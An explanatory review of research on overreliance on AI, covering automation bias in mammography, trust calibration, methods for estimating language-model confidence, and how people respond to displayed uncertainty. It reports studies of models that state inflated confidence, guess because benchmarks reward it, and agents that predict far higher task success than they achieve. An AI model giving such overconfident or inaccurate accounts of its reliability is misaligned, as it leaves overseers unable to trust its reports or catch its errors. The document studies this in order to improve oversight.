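# Designing AI to show its uncertainty, present evidence and preserve human skill

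## What overreliance is and why these design principles were proposed

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping an AI system. Most commonly, the system gives a verdict, meaning its answer or recommendation but not the material behind it, and a person decides whether to act on that verdict. For example, radiologists review suspicious spots that software has marked on a scan, and programmers review code that a language model has written. This oversight protects people only if the reviewer notices when the verdict is wrong. Reviewers often do not notice, and much of the research on designing AI tools is about how to change that.

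*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) shows this failure in an experiment with ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious regions. In 14 cases, the woman had cancer and the software failed to mark it. The readers found a median of 71% of these cancers when working alone and 39% when using the software.

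Researchers use the term overreliance to mean accepting AI output that is wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. Their examples include lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. One common explanation is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary information. Aviation researchers described this bias before anyone studied it in clinics. It can lead people to follow a bad instruction, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm, as with the missed cancers. The opposite failure is underreliance, which means rejecting or ignoring AI output that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is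 wrong.

Eye tracking in the mammography experiment offered a partial explanation. On the cancers that the software missed, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less hard when the software failed to highlight the right area. But this rate fell by only about 6%, while detection fell by nearly half, so some readers may well have seen the lesion and dismissed it.

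Every reader did the unaided round first. On 14 cancer-free cases that the software wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared a median of 21% alone and 39% with AI. Like the fall in sensitivity, this means they recalled fewer women for further tests, so part of that fall could reflect a general shift in the readers' threshold between rounds. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes one normal mammogram on which the software's marks scored only 10 and 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers flagged something on it when working alone, and two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them. The readers also had little experience with AI, and the researchers tested only one vendor's product.

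Four design principles aim at appropriate reliance. The system shows how uncertain it is, so that people can focus on the doubtful cases. It gives people evidence instead of a verdict, so that they must reach the conclusion themselves. It makes its errors easy to catch and reverse. It also keeps its users able to do the task without it, since a reader who cannot interpret a mammogram alone is unlikely to notice when the software is wrong about one. The screening software only partly followed the first principle, because it marked only regions that scored 10 or more, so a region scoring 9 looked the same as a region scoring 0.

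### Average accuracy and error-catching

Whether a design helps depends on what one counts. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. Then the person's overall accuracy is

*a* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *a*) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong).

The second accuracy in that sum is the error-catching rate: the share of the AI's wrong cases in which the person still decides correctly.

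Take an invented example in which the AI is right 80% of the time. One interface shows its verdict. People using it are correct in 95% of the cases the AI gets right and 35% of the cases it gets wrong, so their overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 35 = 83%. Another interface shows only the evidence, and its users score 85% and 70%, which gives 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 70 = 82%. Over 1,000 cases the two compare like this:

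| | Verdict shown | Evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 83% | 82% |
| AI errors caught (of 200) | 70 | 140 |
| Cases the AI had right and the person got wrong (of 800) | 40 | 120 |

On average, the two designs perform about equally, with perhaps a slight edge to the first. But people using the second design catch twice as many of the AI's errors, 70 more than with the first. They also go wrong in 80 more cases where the AI was right.

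Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Here the evidence-only design is better if an uncaught AI error does more than about 1.14 times as much harm as a lost correct answer (80 divided by 70). Suppose instead that the AI is right 99% of the time and people behave as before. The AI would then make ten errors in a thousand cases. The evidence-only design would catch 3.5 more of them on average but lose 99 more correct answers, so an uncaught error would have to do about 28 times as much harm to justify it. The more accurate the AI is, the more harmful its remaining errors must be to justify this kind of design.

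Oversight, though, depends on how often a person catches the AI's errors, and average accuracy can be high even when they catch none. A person who approved every verdict without reading it would catch no errors, yet would score 80% in the first version of the example and 99% in the second.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard reporting scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, so *a* was 0.7. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The accounting rule combines these into overall accuracies of roughly 62% and 71%, which hide how much less accurate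 both groups were when the suggestion was wrong.

More experienced radiologists were more accurate than less experienced ones by under three percentage points when the AI's suggestion was right and by nearly 26 when it was wrong. If the AI had erred in only 5% of cases and the radiologists had behaved the same way, the overall gap would have been under four points, and experience would have looked like a minor advantage. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated, so these percentages measure how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how they work with a tool in use.

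The rule also helps reconcile findings that seem to conflict. Pesapane notes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a week after the mammography experiment appeared, the same journal, *Radiology*, published a study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists toward that of breast specialists. Both results can be true, because software that finds many cancers a generalist would overlook can raise the generalist's overall detection rate even while making them worse at detecting the cancers it misses. It doesn't follow that the human and the machine will reliably catch what the other misses, and a joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, observes that recent studies question that premise. Whether the pair outperforms the AI alone is a separate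 question.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The principle of preserving human skill is much older than today's AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. It begins with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

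An operator who mostly monitors an automated process gets little practice at controlling it. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with the fewest possible actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. These physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a novice. Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. Operators build a working understanding of a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching does not replace this. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

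When something goes wrong, the situation is probably unusual, so the operator needs more skill than normal just when they have less. They also lack a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Operators who ran a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. If the process responds badly, an operator out of practice cannot easily tell whether the plant or their own clumsy correction is at fault.

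Bainbridge thought it would be no easier to have the operator only monitor the system and call someone else when needed. That person would also be out of practice, and vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Worse, if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear what standard the human should use to judge the computer. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

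Several of Bainbridge's remedies look like early versions of the modern principles. Automatic systems should fail obviously. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Bainbridge also saw that the remedies might conflict, because people who can absorb a display without thinking may learn little about the process behind it.

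Someone checking an AI's verdicts is in one respect worse off than a plant operator. A plant in trouble often sets off an alarm (though Bainbridge warned that automatic control can camouflage a failure until it is too late), but a missed tumour does not. The checker therefore needs the skill in every case, including those that look routine. There is some evidence that skill protects against AI errors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study with radiology residents, misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant cases but did not reduce the accuracy of residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation. The early-stage group put only 44% of malignant cases in the right BI-RADS category even when the AI was correct, so inexperience accounts for part of their difficulty. The study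 also compares people who have the skill with people who have yet to acquire it, so it does not show whether using AI takes the skill away, which would have to be measured separately.

### Matching trust to what a system can do

Bainbridge explained why people may be unable to catch a machine's errors. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), examined when people try to catch them. Their review opens with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Earlier researchers had named these failures misuse and disuse, which correspond closely to overreliance and underreliance.

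Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour, which trust influences along with workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own ability. Trust is appropriate when it fits the system's real capability, and this fit has three parts. Calibration means the overall level of trust matches the overall level of capability. (Engineers also call an AI itself calibrated when, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.) Resolution means trust changes by a suitable amount when capability changes. Specificity means trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment rather than to the system as a whole.

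Calibrating trust to an AI's overall accuracy is nearly useless on its own for catching errors. Suppose a reader knows that an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, so they accept a random 80% of its answers and reverse the rest. They will be correct on 80% of the cases the AI gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong, for an overall accuracy of 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, compared with 80% if they had accepted every answer. The reader accepts the right share of answers, but without regard to which ones are correct. To do better, people need a way to tell whether each answer is likely to be right, which the principles on uncertainty and evidence are meant to provide.

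Lee and See summed up their advice to designers as "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They recommended showing a system's past performance and how that performance varies with the situation, showing intermediate results in a form operators can understand, and simplifying the algorithm. They also said that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes be better than a more capable one that operators can't understand.

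Their review also gives a less pessimistic view of monitoring than Bainbridge's. In one study, operators whose only job was to watch the automation detected almost all of its failures. People detected fewer failures when they had both highly reliable automation and other tasks, and experienced pilots did no better. In another experiment, handing the monitoring task back to people for ten minutes substantially improved their later detection of failures, which fits Bainbridge's suggestion of regular hands-on control.

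By 2019, general advice for software designers included ideas like these. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, by Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), most of them at Microsoft, condensed 168 candidate recommendations into 18 guidelines. Under these guidelines, designers should make clear how well a system can do its job and have it offer less when it is in doubt. Users should be able to find out why the system did what it did, and to dismiss or correct it easily. The guidelines cover uncertainty and error handling fairly well, but they cover evidence only loosely, because a user who gets an explanation still gets the system's verdict with it. None of the 18 is about preserving the user's own skill.

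To test the list, 49 design practitioners looked for examples of each guideline in 20 popular products, including navigation apps, email filters and voice assistants. They found 313 cases of a product following a guideline and 277 of a product breaking one. Products broke some guidelines more often than they followed them, including those on stating how well the system works and explaining its behaviour. The exercise showed that designers could understand the guidelines and find places to apply them. It did not measure whether people caught more of a product's mistakes when it followed the guidelines, and in many of these products a mistake hardly matters. For example, one practitioner cited a music recommender that was open about its limits because it used the words "we think you'll like", but a user who misses an error there only hears a song they don't enjoy.

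## How an AI system estimates its own uncertainty

To show people how uncertain an AI's answer is, a designer needs a confidence figure, which is a number or phrase for how likely the answer is to be right. The mammography software gave each region it examined a score out of 100. A language model writes text one word or piece of a word at a time and has no built-in score for a whole answer, so developers have to derive one.

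### Getting a confidence figure from a language model

The most direct method uses the probabilities the model computes as it writes. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, as *Semantic Energy* (2025) sets out. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36.

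The probability a model assigns to an answer applies only to that exact wording. A model may assign a high total probability to one date but split it among "March 1912", "in March 1912" and "It was March 1912", so each wording looks doubtful. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes this as mixing uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing. Long answers also score lower than short ones because their probability is the product of more numbers below one.

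A follow-up question gets round the wording problem. In *EpiCaR* (2026), the model first answers, and then the researchers ask whether the answer is correct and read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word:

confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it whether its answer is correct, then divide the probability it assigns to "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. This estimate depends on how well the model can evaluate its own answers, which it may do poorly on the same questions it gets wrong.

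An even simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence. This needs no access to the model's internal probabilities, so anyone with a chat window can do it. However, according to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), this statement is just more generated text. The model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right when they express it. Its stated confidence tends to be too high, and even a model whose self-assessments are informative on familiar material becomes less reliable on unfamiliar material.

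Another approach is to ask the same question many times and use the share of answers that match the most common one as the confidence. The answers can vary because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different wrong dates, and that disagreement is a useful warning. But when they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. The right answer is 1. At least five of the ten answers must have been the same wrong number, so this method would have given that error a confidence of 50% or more. Repeated sampling measures only consistency, so it can miss errors that the model makes repeatedly. It also takes roughly 20 times as much computation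 to generate 20 samples as to generate one.

Counting how many sampled answers agree is easy when the answers are A, B, C or D, but when they are sentences, the system needs a way to decide which ones agree. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. Two answers go in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other. "Born in March" and "born on 3 March" go in different groups, because the first does not imply the second. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a sorting procedure that compares each new answer with one representative of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

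If group *k* contains a share *p*ₖ of the samples, the semantic entropy, in the version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Suppose ten samples fall into groups of seven, two and one. With natural logarithms, *H* = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. If all ten had differed, *H* would have been log 10, or 2.30. Dividing 0.80 by 2.30 gives 0.35 on a scale from 0 (all agree) to 1 (all differ). Subtracting this from 1 gives a confidence figure of 0.65, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that such answers are right 65% of the time.

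Semantic entropy solves the phrasing problem but doesn't detect consistent errors. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, the entropy is zero. Some versions weight the groups by token probabilities, but according to *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, small changes to the model can shift those probabilities a lot. To avoid generating several answers to each question, *Semantic Entropy Probes* trains a small add-on to predict the semantic entropy from the model's internal activity.

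### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration, the match between an AI's confidence and its actual accuracy, is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. With *N* answers in total and *n* in a given group,

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|, summed over the groups.

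The Brier score needs no groups. It averages the squared gap between each answer's confidence *c* and its outcome *y*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*c* − *y*)²

Lower is better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. Suppose a model gives five answers at 90% confidence and four are right, then gives five at 60% and two are right. Its ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and the wrong one adds 0.81. Each right answer at 60% adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 2.25, and dividing by the ten answers gives 0.225.

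If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model reports a confidence of *c*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*². This is lowest, and therefore best, when *c* equals *p*, so reporting a confidence above or below *p* makes the expected score worse.

The model in this example is overconfident in both groups, and a developer can correct that without retraining it. The developer takes held-out questions, which have known answers and played no part in building the system, and measures how often the model is right at each confidence level. The system then displays 80% whenever the model's confidence is 90%, and 40% whenever it is 60%. If the pattern holds on new questions, the ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.20. Real recalibration needs far more than ten answers. Isotonic regression, a common method, fits a step function that never decreases, so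 a higher raw confidence never becomes a lower displayed one. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number chosen to fit the held-out data. Both methods depend on new questions resembling the held-out ones.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Calibration alone does not help people find errors. A model that reports 70% confidence on every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero. But someone with time to check only 100 of its 1,000 answers cannot use the confidence figures to choose which ones, and will find about 30 of the 300 errors, the same as by checking at random.

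Suppose a second model is also right 700 times in 1,000, but reports 90% confidence on 500 answers, of which 450 are right, and 50% on the other 500, of which 250 are right. Its ECE is also zero, but a person who checks 100 of the low-confidence answers will find about 50 errors. The second model has discrimination, the ability to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. Researchers often measure this by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The first model scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin, and the second about 74%. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and is 0.21 for the first model and 0.17 for the second.

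Poor calibration is much easier to fix than a failure to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigned 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would be terribly calibrated, but recalibration could change those figures to 100% and 0%. Recalibration can't help a model that always reports 70%, because its right and wrong answers have the same score.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 20 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, on questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. They compared the model's average stated confidence with a measure computed from the samples, using the rate of agreement for multiple-choice questions and semantic entropy for free-text ones. After isotonic regression on 40% of the questions, stated confidence did best, with a Brier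 score of 0.174. Asking a model how confident it is can therefore be competitive with more elaborate methods. However, the model's confidence was distributed similarly over its right and wrong answers.

A rough calculation from the reported accuracy figures suggests that the model's confidence, which scored 0.174, mostly separated hard datasets from easy ones and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones within a dataset. The model was right on 69% of the test questions, and reporting 69% confidence every time would score about 0.21. Its accuracy ranged from 19% on one very hard exam to 87% on a set of factual search questions. Reporting the model's average accuracy on the dataset each question came from would score about 0.18, though the 0.174 and 0.18 figures may not cover exactly the same questions.

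### Why training and testing can reward guessing

A language model first learns to predict a huge body of text. This stage tends to produce good calibration, because a model whose probabilities were systematically too high or too low could improve its predictions by adjusting them. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions at this stage and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that the later training reduces the rate of false statements even though it harms calibration.

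A model that is well calibrated after the first stage of training can still make false statements. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them by memorising them. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but most tests discourage that.

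Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and declining earns nothing. So even when *p* is small, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a decent answer containing false statements.

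The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, a guess earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*). To make declining the best choice below some confidence *t*, set *k* / (1 + *k*) equal to *t* and solve for *k*:

*k* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want the major benchmarks to adopt such penalties and to state the threshold in the instructions. If the threshold is secret, either a cautious model or a bold one can score higher, depending on a threshold that neither was given.

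The argument shows that guessing raises the expected score on these tests, but not how much of real models' guessing comes from this incentive. The large differences between current models suggest that developers already have considerable control over how much their models guess.

### How often current models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test designed to count guesses. They work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. The original version has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models get no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if confident. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is

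incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This measure is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. A second measure, the net score, is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and a confidence threshold of 50%. A model that declined every question would score zero, enough for fourth place among the 36 models in the 2025 paper.

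The firm updated the questions in October 2026 and removed those that had become too easy. On the new version, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

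These rates measure the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, but they are easily misread as the share of all its answers that are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has the top net score on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It got 79% of the questions right and scored 67, so it must have got about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate is around 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's, because that 12% is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. The table gives similar figures for other models and shows how their net scores would change with a higher penalty. All the numbers are approximate because they are calculated from rounded results.

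| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score, penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Which model is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.2 is well ahead with a penalty of 1 and roughly ties with the two Gemini models with a penalty of 3, while Argon wins easily with a penalty of 9. This comparison is a little unfair to the models that answer more readily, because they weren't told about the higher penalties and might have declined more often if they had been.

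A low hallucination rate is not enough to make a model useful, because a model can get one by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to, and many that it does. The third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. The rate also depends on settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4% with medium reasoning effort and 11% with high.

Some leaderboards now give models credit for not guessing. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to not hallucinating. A separate Artificial Analysis index includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and lets models decline to answer them. Kalai and colleagues had listed that exam among those that give no credit for "I don't know".

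### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, mostly learn through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, it encourages guessing, as a test marked only right or wrong does. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained this way as systematically overconfident. Their stated confidence also clusters at a few values shared by right and wrong answers, which weakens discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) as well as calibration.

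One fix is to reward accurate confidence too, for instance with the Brier score. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training on stated confidence left the model's reasoning accuracy intact, and most of its remaining errors came with low confidence. But *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* found that stated figures could still bunch together after such training, and got better results by reading confidence from inside the model rather than from the number it writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that the figures bunch because a model that nearly always writes 95% at the start of training rarely writes 40%, so training has little chance to reward it for doing so. Teaching the model to use a wider range of figures before reinforcement learning improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

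Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, have to estimate whether a whole task will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Perhaps an agent reviewing its own solution is biased towards the reasoning behind it. Asking the agent to look for bugs produced the best calibration.

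## How people respond when the uncertainty is shown

Showing an AI's confidence helps people if it makes them doubt the AI's wrong answers more than its right ones. Whether it does depends partly on the quality of the confidence figure and partly on what the display requires people to do with it.

### Forms of display

Readers need to know what a confidence percentage measures. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about possible confidence displays. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, so the user didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Someone who reads the figure correctly still has to decide whether 70%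 is high enough to act on, which depends on how much harm an error would do.

Readers have to guess how much doubt a verbal hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" expresses. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases in a simulated trivia task. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". Reliance is harder to predict for phrases in between. People relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's", though many speakers would use the two interchangeably. These rates are rough, since they move in steps of four percentage points, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase.

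Other displays show which parts of an answer are uncertain, for instance by shading doubtful words or scoring each step of the reasoning. The reader must still work out whether an uncertain part affects the conclusion.

A prediction set replaces the single answer with a short list that contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A longer list signals more doubt, and the reader has to choose from it. Developers usually build these sets with a method called conformal prediction. A developer takes, say, 99 held-out questions, notes the probability the model gave to the right answer on each, and ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest. The 90th becomes the cut-off, and on a new question the system lists every option whose probability is at least that high. If new questions resemble the held-out ones, the right answer's probability is equally likely to fall in any of 100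 places in the ranking. Because 90 of those places are above the cut-off, the list includes the right answer 90% of the time.

Suppose the cut-off is 15%. If the model gives four options probabilities of 95%, 3%, 1% and 1%, the list has one entry. If it gives them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the list has three. The 90% rate is an average over all questions, so the list may omit the right answer more often on hard ones.

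### Whether people notice the signal

People get little sense of a language model's confidence from its ordinary wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 75% to 78%. People who read the models' default explanations scored 59% to 60% on the same measure, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. In an announcement from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers calls these two problems the discrimination gap and the calibration gap, respectively.

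In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the models' real confidence. People's confidence in the answers closely followed the wording. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, even though people who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw no explanation.

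Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of honest wording by keeping only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than it had with the default explanations. This was a simulation, so no participant used a model with consistently honest wording or had the chance to learn that they could rely on that wording.

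Labels outside the text of an answer may have less effect. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 American AI users each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The gap between right and wrong answers was about the same size, so people barely noticed the errors either.

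When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the differences between the displays disappeared. This is unsurprising, because people no longer needed an estimate of its reliability. Trust changed more when a high-confidence answer turned out to be wrong than when a low-confidence answer turned out to be right, so a developer who is unsure how well calibrated a system is may do better to understate its confidence. The experiment measured impressions of a single screenshot, so it cannot show whether people who use a label every day would catch more errors.

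### Whether doubt falls on the wrong answers

A hedge can make people agree with an AI less without helping them find its errors, if it makes them more suspicious of everything the AI produces. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any resources they liked, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. In one group, half of the AI's answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In another, half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

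People who saw AI answers without hedges agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. First-person hedges lowered agreement to 74.8% and raised accuracy to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement, to 77.6%, and raised accuracy, to 67.9%, but these changes were not statistically significant. People who had no AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%.

An exploratory analysis breaks down how often people answered correctly:

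| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

The last column is the error-catching rate. Impersonal hedges made people doubt the particular answers that carried them, but people caught errors in the other answers about as often as they did without hedges. First-person hedges seem to have made people warier of the whole system. People who saw them caught more errors even in unhedged answers, and reported less desire to use the system than the other groups did. In Lee and See's terms, trust in the impersonal group had more specificity, but this didn't help because the hedges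 were random.

Random hedges raised people's accuracy partly because the AI was wrong half the time, so there was a lot to gain from doubting it. In the impersonal group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong. These effects balance when the AI is right 15.2 / (11.7 + 15.2) = 57% of the time. Above that rate, a random impersonal hedge lowers people's accuracy on average. For first-person hedges, the balance point is about 74%. Many AI systems in use are right more often than either figure.

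The other likely reason is that hedges led people to check the answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A search can show whether an answer is right even if the hedge that prompted it was random. This may be why the first-person group did no worse than the group without hedges when the AI was right.

In this experiment, the group that saw first-person hedges was significantly more accurate than the group that saw none. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), however, describes the experiment as showing that hedges lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. That description fits a narrower comparison within the first-person group, where accuracy was 75.7% with hedged answers and 73.6% with unhedged ones.

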